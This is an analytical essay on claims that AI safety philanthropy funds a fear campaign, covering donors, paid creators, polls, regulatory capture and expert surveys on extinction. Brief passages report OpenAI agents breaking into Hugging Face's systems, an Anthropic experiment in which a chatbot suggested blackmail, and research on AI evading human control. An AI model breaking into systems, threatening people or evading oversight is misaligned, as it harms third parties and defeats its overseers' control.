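David Sacks made the accusation on X in November 2025, while he was still advising the White House. Roytburg reports that Sacks called the donors' funding "propaganda money" and said it had paid for a worldwide publicity campaign about "Godlike" AI. As evidence, Sacks cited Nirit Weiss-Blatt's map of groups concerned with existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster) and a poll comparing China with the United States.

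Weiss-Blatt makes the argument in a Freethink essay, *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*. The essay attributes the spread of hundreds of organisations to three donors: Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook; Jaan Tallinn, who helped build Skype; and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the crypto exchange FTX. Roytburg's article adds Vitalik Buterin, creator of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, and puts the donors' combined giving at more than $1 billion. Weiss-Blatt links them to effective altruism, a movement that encourages people to use evidence to do as much good as possible. Some of its members prioritise preventing future catastrophes.

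The argument has force. When a newspaper quotes a think tank, a university centre and a campaign group, readers may take their warnings as three independent opinions. If one foundation pays all three, and would not have funded them had they reached the opposite conclusion, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Weiss-Blatt reasonably asks journalists to report who is giving a warning, what ideas shaped it and who pays for the work.

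Weiss-Blatt made the map by listing organisations that work on existential risk from AI, including university laboratories, nonprofits and blogs, and tracing much of their funding to donors. A grant doesn't show that the donor chose the group's conclusions or that the groups on the map coordinate with one another. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that the reality was "more fragmented and less sinister".

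Some of the warnings also predate Dustin Moskovitz's Facebook fortune. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI in 2000, before Facebook existed, so his interest in the subject cannot have come from that money. Moskovitz's funding may be why so many other people could later make a career of it.

The $1 billion total combines efforts to study the risk with efforts to publicise it. It also leaves out critics of AI who have other funders. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists $500,000 for the Distributed AI Research Institute, whose founder, Timnit Gebru, is a prominent critic of extinction warnings. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research*, by deathisbad, describes a spring 2026 attempt to estimate the staff and spending of every AI safety organisation. Those estimates may help to separate research from advocacy. The client was MATS, a training programme for researchers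 that receives money from the field's largest donor, so outsiders would still need to check the results.

### Where the money went

That donor is Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, provide most of its money. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that the funder committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and "fieldbuilding" (training people and starting organisations), and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. The 2026 figure is roughly the sum that Sacks attributed to a whole network.

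The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a guide for people seeking grants, estimates what each major funder gives:

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Who or what is behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400m | $1bn | Mainly Moskovitz and Tuna |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $350m | Donors whom it advises |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $30m | Tallinn |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | A Swiss nonprofit that also invests for profit |
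| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250m | A large stake in OpenAI |

With the smaller funders, the 2025 column comes to about $550 million, nearly three-quarters of it from Coefficient Giving, though the bulletin counts some money twice. The bulletin's $400 million for Coefficient Giving is higher than the organisation's own $351 million, probably because the two figures cover different sets of grants. Some of the other sums also overstate AI spending. According to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, only 86% of the money from Tallinn's fund went to AI, which would be about $29 million.

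Coefficient Giving does not dispute that the field depends on very few donors. In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), it said that it and its main partner provided a "concentrated share" of the funding, and it asked others to correct its blind spots. It also argued that the field was small, estimating that climate philanthropy was about 20 times larger.

The largest grants pay for research. Coefficient Giving's biggest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation that studies how to make AI behave as intended. Coefficient Giving's staff have also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which develops ways to control AI systems that try to evade human oversight, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress. Smaller sums go to universities, such as the $775,000 for a laboratory at the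 University of California, Berkeley, listed in Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*.

AI companies use some of this work, so it would be odd to call it propaganda. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the software platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in Redwood to help investigate. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reports that Redwood's chief scientist spent six days on OpenAI's premises with two researchers from another organisation.

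But research also supplies material for publicity, so money for science can also help persuasion. Drew Spartz, who runs the YouTube channel Species, told an audience in Berkeley about a video on an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it could resort to blackmail. The video did badly until Spartz found a detail deep in the research paper and replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder". It then reached 10 million views, The Philadelphia Inquirer reports.

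### Advisers in Washington

For about a decade, the donors tried to persuade institutions more than the public. The Inquirer's article says they spent hundreds of millions of dollars on this effort, and that people they supported got jobs in AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government. In October 2023, Politico reported that the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that had received money from Open Philanthropy, was paying the salaries of AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies.

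Open Philanthropy also funded RAND, a research institute that advises the government. According to Naked Capitalism's *“Effective Altruism” Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* (2023), Open Philanthropy gave RAND more than $5 million in April 2023 to study existential risk from AI. That month, RAND scientist Jeff Alstott outlined a plan to convince Congress to require licences for advanced AI systems. Alstott was already a well-known effective altruist, so the grant may have supported his opinion rather than created it.

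This is the best-documented part of the charge. Someone paid by a donor with firm views on AI may help write AI law, and voters are unlikely to know. Fellows and think tanks work under their own names, and outside groups have long paid for fellows in Congress, so this isn't astroturfing. But a legislator who receives similar advice from a fellow and from RAND should know if the same donor funds both.

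Luke Muehlhauser, who works on AI grants at Coefficient Giving, credits most concrete progress to dozens of people working for years behind the scenes rather than to "splashy public communications". He wrote this in *lukeprog's quick takes*, posted under his username on a forum for effective altruists. His account fits a charge of quiet influence but not Sacks's picture of a publicity campaign.

### The turn to paid videos

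The emphasis changed in 2025 and 2026. Jeffrey Ladish, who left Anthropic and founded the nonprofit Palisade Research, concluded that there was plenty of research on how AI could evade human control but too few people to explain it. Groups began paying people who already had audiences.

ControlAI had an obvious reason to pay for collaborations. The Inquirer reports that the videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel drew a total of just over 8,000 views in 2025 and early 2026, while a single paid collaboration drew 1.6 million. The SciShow episode it sponsored drew slightly more.

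The Future of Life Institute (FLI), which campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, can spend much more. It received a cryptocurrency donation worth over half a billion dollars in 2021. Its media fund had supported 30 projects by the spring of 2026 and, according to its application form, planned to spend $100,000 a month. FLI's *Digital Media Accelerator* asks for creators who can explain subjects such as loss of control over AI, misaligned goals and the concentration of power in large technology companies. So applicants propose the content, within themes the fund chooses.

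The Future of Life Institute also gives money to groups that can speak to particular audiences. Its *AI Narrative Project* (2026) is a $250,000 grant to involve storytellers in covering AI safety in the mass media, and its *2025 Grants* includes a faith-based initiative in Utah. Granted AI's *Multistakeholder Engagement for Safe and Prosperous AI*, a listing for grant seekers, mentions support for mobilising trade unions in Germany and Greece and for a project called "Building Parent Power for AI Safety".

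The Frame Fellowship trains creators. Its co-founder reports in *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety* that the first 11 fellows made more than 260 pieces of content, with an estimated 7 million views. That averages about 27,000 views per piece. Fellows received flights, housing and a stipend, according to *The Frame Fellowship*, and 60% of them later obtained funding or contracts from FLI, ControlAI and other organisations. The prospect of funding or contracts may have influenced fellows more than the rule about how much of their output had to concern AI, since a creator who hopes for a contract from ControlAI has a reason not to mock its warnings.

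Fourteen more creators began a second programme in September 2026. *Meet the Fellows* says that some would work inside AI safety groups, including an investigative journalist at the Midas Project. Another would help the group Humans in Control build a "grassroots movement" of parents, workers and veterans. The word "grassroots" deserves the same doubt here as when Build American AI used it for people who had answered its adverts, though funded organisers can start a real movement.

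### Did anyone hide the payment or write the script?

Hank Green has openly acknowledged ControlAI's sponsorship of SciShow. He also said in a statement that he leans toward thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us", so the sponsorship evidently did not buy his agreement. But one famous presenter's openness is little evidence of whether smaller creators disclosed their sponsorships, and nobody appears to have checked systematically whether their videos were labelled.

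A proposal from late 2025 shows why such a check would be useful. In *The first AI Safety Creator Affiliate Program*, Akshyae Singh, who also leads the Frame Fellowship, asked donors for up to $55,000 to pay more than 100 small creators. He offered $100 for a video with 5,000 to 50,000 views, $200 for up to 100,000 and $400 above that. Creators would receive briefs with talking points and "narrative hooks", and Singh's team would review the videos before publication, though creators could choose their own presentation. Singh wrote that one advantage of small creators was that audiences see them as "authentic and relatable".

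The proposal doesn't mention labelling the videos as paid, though this does not prove that anyone hid a payment. In other respects, the plan resembles the industry's influencer campaigns, but it was much cheaper. The agency working for Build American AI offered $5,000 for one TikTok video. With six days left to contribute, the appeal had raised nothing, although Singh reported that ten creators had already made at least 15 videos and drawn more than a million views.

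FLI's campaign "Protect What's Human" raises the same question on a larger scale. *谁在给我们制造 AI 焦虑* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), reports that FLI put $8 million into adverts in important states, including one advert in which a mother describes her child's suicide. A public relations firm, People First, sought builders, teachers, parents, musicians and veterans to make content for the campaign. They are real people and may believe what they say. But if they were paid and their posts did not name the sponsor, the posts would be astroturfing, like Build American AI's lifestyle videos. The recruitment page is public, but it does not show whether the finished posts named the sponsor.

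The most troubling account comes from Sabine Hossenfelder, a German physicist with a popular YouTube channel. In September 2026, she published a video titled *I Was Offered Money to Tell You AI Will Kill Us*, and Worrall (2026) uses the same title. According to the Huxiu article, a lobbying firm that would not name its client offered her a large fee, which she refused. The script was already written, including the research papers she should cite and the fear she should show on camera.

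Hossenfelder's account is direct testimony about an attempt at astroturfing, but it does not identify the client. An AI safety group or donor is the most obvious suspect, but people linked to the other side have also published doom-laden material, as with the "John Doomer" account. The firm's contract or emails would show who the client was. She also said that people pay for optimistic messages about AI, and that most deals of both kinds go undisclosed.

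| Case | Did anyone pay the speakers? | What did someone hide? | Are the speakers real? | Who directed the message? | Known reach | Astroturfing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI's SciShow episode | Yes (admitted) | Nothing known | Yes | ControlAI sponsored it; Green kept his own view | 1.8m views | No |
| Frame Fellowship | Yes (admitted) | Nothing about the programme; labels on single videos unchecked | Yes | Fellows, within a rule on subject matter | About 7m views | No, unless fellows concealed its support |
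| Singh's affiliate programme | Planned (documented) | Unknown | Yes | Singh's team, through briefs and reviews (documented) | Over 1m views | Possible |
| "Protect What's Human" creators | Reportedly | Unknown | Yes | People First, for FLI (reported) | Unknown | Unproven |
| Offer to Hossenfelder | Offered and refused (testimony) | The client (testimony) | Yes | Unknown client | None | Attempted |

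Nobody has traced an invented person to an AI safety group. The evidence of undisclosed payments is also weaker on the AI safety side, but nobody has checked the creators who warn about AI with a search like the one that followed the industry's tracked links.

### Who pays for the investigators?

Much of the evidence against the industry comes from publications that have funding or staff from the AI safety field. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism publishes Transformer and pays for reporters in other newsrooms. *The Data Center Fear Factory and the Money That Quietly Runs It*, a hostile article by Amuse on X, names Coefficient Giving, FLI, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and an effective altruism fund as backers of Tarbell's fellowships, and acknowledges that Tarbell does not deny their support.

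The Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch* calculates that Tarbell pays an average of more than $7,600 for each article it supports, and up to $20,000. Reporting is expensive, so a large grant is not in itself evidence of a bribe. The more serious concern is that a funder can influence coverage without changing a word if it only supports reporters who already find AI catastrophe plausible. Comparing the proposals Tarbell accepted with those it rejected would be a fair test of whether it does this.

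Transformer's record counts against the simplest version of the charge. It criticised Public First Action for hiding its donors, and its questions led Anthropic to disclose the limit on its political gift. Both stories embarrassed the side that Tarbell's donors might be expected to favour. Asterisk, a magazine that covers AI, has acknowledged the problem in its own case in a funding request on Manifund, where its editors wrote that Open Philanthropy had been the main funder of their programmes and that they wanted other donors, especially for work on AI.

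The same question about donors applies to the Midas Project, which publishes Model Republic. It hosts a Frame fellow, which already shows that it belongs to the field whose opponents it investigates. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, concedes in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (2026) that many well-funded groups are promoting warnings about AI and that "any powerful interest group deserves skepticism".

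Most of Model Republic's important findings do not require trust in its motives:

| Finding | How can someone else check it? |
|---|---|
| Leading the Future's connection to Acutus | The super PAC admitted that a vendor had used the site |
| Urban Legend's influencer campaigns | Model Republic published the data, and many of the posts and links are public |
| Fake accounts defending Nvidia | Nvidia acknowledged the accounts, though not any part in them |
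| Build American AI's link to "John Doomer" | Harder; readers depend mainly on Johnston and Taylor Lorenz |

Johnston's article on the backlash is less conclusive. After a former Anthropic employee's resignation post spread widely in September 2026, Johnston collected more than 10,000 posts on X and identified dozens of accounts that attacked AI safety advocates. Many belonged to people or groups linked to the industry or the White House, but others to commentators with no known industry ties. The method shares a weakness with Weiss-Blatt's map, because both start with people who say similar things and look for connections between them, which are easy to find in a small political world. Neither can measure how many of those people would have said the same without the money.

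### Did the money make Americans distrust AI?

Sacks's main evidence for an effect on the public is that 83% of people in China saw more benefit than harm in AI, compared with 39% in the United States. The figures come from a 2024 Ipsos survey that Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025* reproduced. The question was about products and services that use AI, so respondents may have thought more readily of a chatbot or a shopping app than of human extinction.

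Results from the other countries in the survey make Sacks's explanation less convincing. Optimism was also very high in Indonesia (80%) and Thailand (77%), while Canada (40%) and the Netherlands (36%) were close to the United States. His explanation would require American donors to have shaped opinion across the West but not in much of Asia. Fortune's *David Sacks warns America could lose the AI race because of pessimism* (2026) quotes Sacks himself as saying at Davos in January 2026 that optimism about AI is "a lot lower" in Western countries.

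There are several simpler explanations. People in fast-growing economies have seen incomes rise as new technology arrived, whereas many Americans associate technology with social media and lost jobs. China's government promotes AI and controls the press, and some respondents may hesitate to criticise a national priority. Ipsos surveys people online, and warns that its samples in China and some other countries are more urban, educated and affluent than the population.

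The timing is also a problem, because American optimism in the same survey had risen by four points since 2022, while extinction warnings were becoming front-page news. The survey also came before the Frame Fellowship and ControlAI's most successful paid collaboration. Even if each of the roughly 14 million views claimed for the paid videos and creator programmes with published figures came from a different American adult, those videos and programmes would have reached only about one adult in 20.

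Polls by the Pew Research Center give Sacks a little more support. The share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023. Prominent open letters about extinction appeared in 2023, some from groups these donors funded, but that was also the first year most people had heard of ChatGPT. Concern then stayed at about 50% through 2025, while Coefficient Giving more than doubled its spending. If a campaign were driving opinion, concern should have risen noticeably as the campaign grew.

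The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, found that the public ranked existential risk lowest among possible concerns about AI, behind job losses and harm to human relationships. Seismic has a reason to publicise this result, since it suggests that donors should pay for more publicity. Still, the result suggests that the $1 billion supposedly spent on frightening people about extinction had little effect. Adelstein likewise told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and jobs.

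Weiss-Blatt's essay contains another explanation for frightening coverage. A Guardian journalist said that an article on worst-case scenarios for AI had five times as many readers as one on best-case scenarios. News organisations therefore had a commercial reason to print warnings whether or not a donor paid for them. Decades of films about murderous machines had also prepared the audience for such warnings.

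Defenders of the charge can reply that it could be true even though few people fear extinction, because the campaign need not mention extinction. AI safety groups have studied which messages work on which audiences. In a summary of Weiss-Blatt's research, Ben's Bites reports that the phrase "dangerous AI" did better with Republicans and "superintelligent AI" with Democrats. *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, a letter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, expresses respect for people who sincerely fear extinction but objects to groups that survey the public to find whatever messages will turn it against AI. FLI, which was founded to prevent catastrophes, also campaigns on other harms, as in its advert about a child's suicide.

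Anyone who attributes the warnings to a donor-funded campaign would still have to explain why anger about AI often takes a form that the donors did not choose. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* describes the rise of hostility to AI as something of a disappointment for traditional safety advocates, and gives the example of a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez for a moratorium on data centres. People who live beside a proposed data centre have their own reasons to object.

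Public attention to the risk of extinction from AI jumped in September 2026, long after most of the early spending. Six months earlier, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) had described the subject as one that people had dropped. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) says Jacob Coxon's resignation post then led millions to discover that AI researchers routinely discuss the odds of extinction. Johnston cites Blue Rose Research polling in which AI's importance to the public rose more in a week than in the previous year. The post apparently drew public attention that years of grants had not, though the donors may still have helped indirectly by supporting researchers and journalists who were ready to explain the subject once people asked about it.

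FLI ran its adverts in selected states, so researchers could measure their direct effect by comparing surveys from before and after the campaign in those states with surveys from similar states it left out. If distrust rose more where the adverts ran, that would be much better evidence than a comparison between China and the United States.

### Which side has more money?

Either side can make itself look like the underdog by choosing which money to count. Sacks's $1 billion figure covers years of research as well as advocacy, so it should not be compared with what Leading the Future raised for politics in a single election cycle.

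| Kind of spending | AI safety side | AI industry side | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 congressional elections | $44.4m | $27.9m | Another count puts the two sides about level; staff of AI companies gave some of the safety side's money |
| Issue adverts | $8m from FLI | $10m campaign by Build American AI | Only the best-known campaigns |
| Paid creators | $100,000 a month planned by FLI | $5,000 offered for one TikTok video | Neither side has published a total |
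| Federal lobbying, 2024 | No reliable total | Meta, $24.4m; OpenAI, $1.8m | Meta's figure covers every subject it lobbies on |
| Philanthropy, mostly outside politics | About $550m in 2025 | OpenAI Foundation, $250m expected in 2026 | Leaves out companies' own research budgets |

The safety side was at least as well funded as the industry in congressional races, and its philanthropy is far larger than the industry's known political spending. But tax law limits the political use of that money. An ordinary American charity may not campaign for or against candidates, and lobbying can be only a limited part of its work.

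The Bull Moose Project, a conservative group, produced much larger numbers by ignoring such distinctions. Its report says that a network around Coefficient Giving has spent $5.9 billion and pledged another $37.8 billion, according to a New York Post article quoted in Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*. Coefficient Giving has given away about $7 billion in total, according to *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), and is a major funder of global health and animal welfare. If the $5.9 billion includes that work, much of the "doomer" money paid for things like malaria prevention. The report's narrower total of $611 million still combines gifts to candidates with grants to AI safety organisations.

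Pixel Envy points out that the Post quoted Nathan Leamer of Build American AI on "AI doomerism" without telling readers who funds his group. A journalist following Weiss-Blatt's advice would have caught the omission.

Future donations could be much larger than any of these sums. Smith cites Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, who estimates that the planned stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI could create $370 billion in philanthropic assets. If the owners gave away a tenth of that each year and 1% of those gifts went to publicity about AI, that would be $370 million a year. By comparison, AI super PACs on both sides spent a total of $79 million on the 2026 congressional elections.

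## Are the warnings a company plot, a fringe view or a cause of violence?

Many of the most alarming statements about AI come from employees of AI companies, who don't need philanthropists' money. Some critics conclude that the warnings are a company plot. Others say that few experts share them, or that they lead to violence. The companies did not invent the warnings, though they may benefit from them. The view is not fringe, since about half of AI researchers in the main surveys give a catastrophe at least a 10% chance. The surveys are much weaker evidence that a catastrophe is close. The man accused of attacking Sam Altman's home in April 2026 apparently feared extinction from AI, but nobody has shown that he would have stayed away without the warnings he read.

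### Three versions of the plot

In the first version, the warnings serve as advertising. "Doomsaying is great marketing", according to an essay in the science magazine Undark, because a technology that could end human existence must be very powerful. A business that hears this may worry less about extinction than about falling behind competitors that use AI.

In the second version, the warning is a distraction. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) begins with a meeting of American cigarette executives in New York in December 1953. Faced with evidence that smoking was harmful, they decided to call for more research instead of disputing the findings directly. Kayser-Bril, who works for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, thinks AI companies avoid regulation in a different way, by filling public debate with future risks such as extinction,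 which leaves less time to discuss lost jobs or pollution. Researchers have run experiments on whether warnings have this effect, but even if they do, that would not show that companies intended it.

The third version is the charge of regulatory capture, which David Sacks made against Anthropic. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that the super PACs opposed to strict regulation say "doomers" promote rules that will favour Anthropic. They can point out that Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, two of the largest donors to AI safety groups, were also early investors in the company.

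A company that only wanted publicity would not need to support any law, but one seeking regulatory capture would. None of the versions of the plot claim describes the whole industry well. Jensen Huang of Nvidia opposes the warnings, and the largest donors to Leading the Future pay for a network that ridicules them. Those donors would have little reason to fund such a network if talk of extinction helped everyone who sells AI. Any plot would have to be limited to a few companies, mainly Anthropic and OpenAI.

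### Talking Points Memo and Scott Alexander

Josh Marshall's *Who Is Behind the AI/Existential Risk Scare?* appeared on 6 October 2026 in Talking Points Memo, the political news site he founded. Marshall found it bizarre that the industry calls AI essential and inevitable while also saying it has a significant chance of killing everyone within a few years. He pointed to three overlapping communities: rationalists, who try to improve how people reason; effective altruists; and longtermists, who give great moral weight to the distant future. He found their members everywhere, both among the people who build AI and among those who warn about it.

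This is a complaint about a subculture more than an accusation of fraud. In September, in Talking Points Memo's *We Need to Talk about AI, the 'Rationalists' and 'Longtermism'*, Marshall had called the popular forms of these ideas absurd, but added that "we can't go from ERL is absurd to AI is fine". (ERL is his abbreviation for the three movements.) In a follow-up two days after the October post, Talking Points Memo's *The AI Panic and the Hunt for Reliable Narrators*, he described a RAND report on AI risk that a friend had sent him. He thought its main recommendations sensible, including public control over decisions that companies now make alone. But he found that its footnotes led overwhelmingly to the same few thinkers and the institutes around them, and he did not know whom else to trust.

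In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, published on 15 October, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) addresses "cynical commentators" in general and calls all three versions of the plot theory clearly false. Alexander, too, has a stake in the argument, as a well-known rationalist who in 2025 helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI may wipe out humanity.

Alexander first argues that experts outside the big companies worry just as much as those inside. He cites a survey of 1,580 researchers, mostly academics, in which over half put the chance of extinction or a similar disaster at 10% or more. He also cites Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who both turned to warning the public in 2023. They shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yann LeCun, who isn't worried and runs an AI company worth $3 billion.

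The argument refutes the claim that only companies issue warnings. It does not establish that outsiders are "just as concerned", because Alexander gives no matching figure for company employees. Hinton is also an imperfect example of an outsider, since he worked at Google for a decade until 2023. Resignations are better evidence of motive. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares. Jacob Coxon probably gave up millions by leaving Anthropic. Neither would have done this to raise the value of a company's stock. But people who resign in protest are the most worried employees, so their views do not show what a typical colleague thinks.

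Alexander's second argument is that Dario Amodei and Altman voiced these fears before they led AI companies. Amodei took part in a long recorded discussion of the danger with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others in October 2013, when neither Anthropic nor OpenAI existed and he did not work in technology. In 2017, as an ordinary OpenAI employee, he told an interviewer that he feared an arms race in which companies neglected safety. Altman wrote on his blog in February 2015, ten months before OpenAI was announced, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

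So neither man adopted the belief to sell a chatbot, which is strong evidence against the theory that companies made the warnings up. It is weaker evidence about why companies repeat them today, because an executive can sincerely believe something and still mention it most often when it is useful. The 2013 discussion also gives Marshall some support, because a future company head and a leading critic of AI companies were debating strategy in the same small circle, which is the overlap that troubled him.

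Alexander also argues that such plots would be "incredibly dumb", and the politics of 2026 partly support him. Abdul El-Sayed won a Senate seat in Michigan after proposing a ban on superintelligence, which several of these companies hope to build. Few companies would choose to promote their product with a message that leads politicians to propose banning it. But companies sometimes adopt foolish strategies, so this evidence makes a plot less likely without ruling it out.

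### What regulatory capture would look like

The capture theory can be checked against laws. A company that wanted to shut out rivals would favour rules that impose high fixed costs, such as licensing requirements, because a large firm can absorb those costs more easily than a small one. It would oppose exemptions for small developers. It would also try to avoid rules that restricted its own products or made the company easier to sue.

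| Proposal | Whom it would affect most | What the companies did | Does this fit capture? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licences for the most capable models, 2023 | Companies near the frontier, including newcomers | Altman proposed them to the Senate | Partly; he also wanted to spare small firms |
| California's SB 1047, 2024 | Developers of models that cost over $100m to train | OpenAI and Meta opposed it; Anthropic asked for weaker terms, then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs | No for OpenAI; mixed for Anthropic |
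| California's SB 53, 2025 | Mostly developers with annual revenue above $500m | Anthropic supported it; OpenAI wanted the state to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements | Only in a weak form |
| Ban on state AI laws, 2025 | All developers, by freeing them from rules | OpenAI had supported the idea; Anthropic opposed the moratorium | No; this is ordinary resistance to regulation |
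| Limits on chip exports to China | Nvidia and Chinese AI companies | Anthropic supported them; Nvidia opposed them | Both positions suit the company that holds them |
| California ballot measure on children and AI, 2026 | Companies that offer chatbots | OpenAI backed it and funded the coalition for it | Yes, if critics are right that it would have limited lawsuits |

Altman's 2023 licensing proposal is the best example for people who think the warnings are an attempt at regulatory capture, because a licence can keep competitors out. But OpenAI did not pursue licensing for long. It opposed SB 1047 in 2024, and in May 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. A company using fear to obtain strict rules would not normally oppose them when legislators proposed them.

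Anthropic's record is harder to judge. SB 53 places its heaviest duties on large companies, whereas a plan to crush start-ups would burden small ones. However, Anthropic already published the kind of safety policies the law requires, so it had to change little, while rivals with less to publish had to catch up. Anthropic also tried to soften SB 1047 by removing the state's power to act before any harm occurred, the part that would have restricted Anthropic most. This record is equally consistent with a mild form of capture and with a company that sincerely wants rules but prefers ones it can accept. Support for a law that hurt Anthropic more than its competitors would be better evidence of sincerity than any law in the table.

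The children's ballot measure may be the clearest case of a company seeking rules on terms favourable to itself, and it had nothing to do with extinction. Concern for children was more useful for that purpose than warnings of catastrophe could have been.

Employees of the leading companies have asked for something more radical than SB 53. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement, 1,171 of them asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately slow the most advanced AI development. The signatories include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. They wrote that competition prevents any company or country from slowing down alone.

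A sceptic could reply that a coordinated slowdown would protect the leading companies from being overtaken, and that asking for tools requires no sacrifice. The signatories do not ask for a slowdown now or commit any employer to one. But their statement would be a strange way to promote a product, since it warns that AI may advance beyond people's ability to understand or control it.

Kokotajlo told The Philadelphia Inquirer that AI safety advocates do not raise the alarm to help AI companies. He said many instead risk being "too cozy" with the companies and reluctant to propose measures that would really hurt them.

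### How much does a motive matter?

A person can profit from saying something true. A company that sells smoke alarms has a financial reason to warn about fires, but fires are still a real danger. A motive for warning is therefore not evidence that the danger is imaginary. It does affect how much anyone should learn from the warning, and the size of that effect can be worked out.

Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 10% chance that a planned AI system is dangerous, and an executive whose company would gain from alarm warns about it. The executive would warn with probability 0.9 if the system were dangerous and 0.8 if it were safe. In 1,000 such cases, the system would be dangerous in 100, and the executive would warn in 90 of them. It would be safe in 900, and the executive would warn in 720 of them. Of the 810 warnings, 90 would be correct, or about 11%, so the warning should raise the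 legislator's estimate by only about one percentage point.

A researcher with little to gain might warn with probability 0.9 if the danger were real but only 0.3 if it were not. The researcher would then give 90 correct warnings and 270 false ones, so the legislator's estimate should rise to 25%. The table adds two more cases.

| Who gives the warning | Chance of warning if the danger is real | Chance of warning if it is not | Estimate afterwards |
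|---|---|---|---|
| An executive who gains from alarm | 0.9 | 0.8 | 11% |
| A researcher with little to gain | 0.9 | 0.3 | 25% |
| Two such researchers who judged independently | 0.9 each | 0.3 each | 50% |
| An executive whose sales would suffer | 0.3 | 0.02 | 63% |

The estimate rises in every row. A self-interested warning may be almost no evidence of danger, but it is not a reason to think the danger less likely unless the speaker is more likely to warn when there is no danger. Anyone who becomes more confident that AI is safe after hearing Amodei warn of catastrophe has made a mistake.

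The two researchers raise the estimate to 50% only because each looked at the evidence separately. If the second repeated the first's view, the estimate should stay at 25%. Marshall's complaint that the footnotes led back to the same few authors is useful on this point.

Amodei's case shows how hard it is to choose these probabilities for real people. His long record of warnings, including those in 2013, is good evidence that he is sincere and suggests that he does not give them for money. But it is poor evidence that he responds to new facts, because someone who was giving warnings before today's systems existed might have continued however those systems turned out. A change of mind is better evidence of that. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reported that Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who once worked at OpenAI, now saw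 a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

Reassurances should be judged the same way. Huang sells AI chips and LeCun runs an AI company, so each would have a reason to play down the danger even if it were real. This does not make them wrong either. The only way to avoid the problem is to rely less on testimony and more on evidence that others can check, such as an experiment that a rival laboratory can repeat.

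### What AI researchers say about extinction

The best-known survey of experts is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Grace, Stewart and colleagues. In October 2023 they contacted people who had recently published in six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 replied. They asked respondents one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

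| What might cause the disaster | People who answered | Median estimate | Mean estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Humans' inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high numbers. Depending on the question, between 41% and 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more, so concern about catastrophe extends well beyond a few campaigners, at least among those who replied.

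In the survey, about 68% of researchers thought good outcomes from machines better than people at every task were more likely than bad ones. Slightly more wanted AI to progress faster over the next five years (38%) than slower (35%). More than half said people's concerns about future risks were largely or almost entirely due to misunderstandings of AI research. Many evidently took the risk of extinction seriously but thought the public worried for the wrong reasons.

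The survey's wording is also broad. It includes permanent disempowerment, which people might survive, and two of the three questions have no time limit. Evan Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance that all humans will die within a decade is a far stronger claim, and the survey doesn't show how many researchers would agree with it.

One reason to distrust the exact figures is that respondents asked about a disaster caused by losing control of AI gave higher estimates, on average, than those asked about a disaster caused by AI in general. The first is one kind of the second, so it cannot be more likely. Mentioning a specific cause probably made a disaster easier to imagine. Grace and colleagues acknowledge such effects and say that AI researchers have no special skill at forecasting.

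Only 15% of the people they contacted took part, and those who did may have been unusually interested in the subject. Such self-selection can make a large difference to the results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people who came to a Harvard University event on the topic were asked, before it began, almost the same question as the researchers. Their average answer was about 50%, roughly three times the researchers' 16%.

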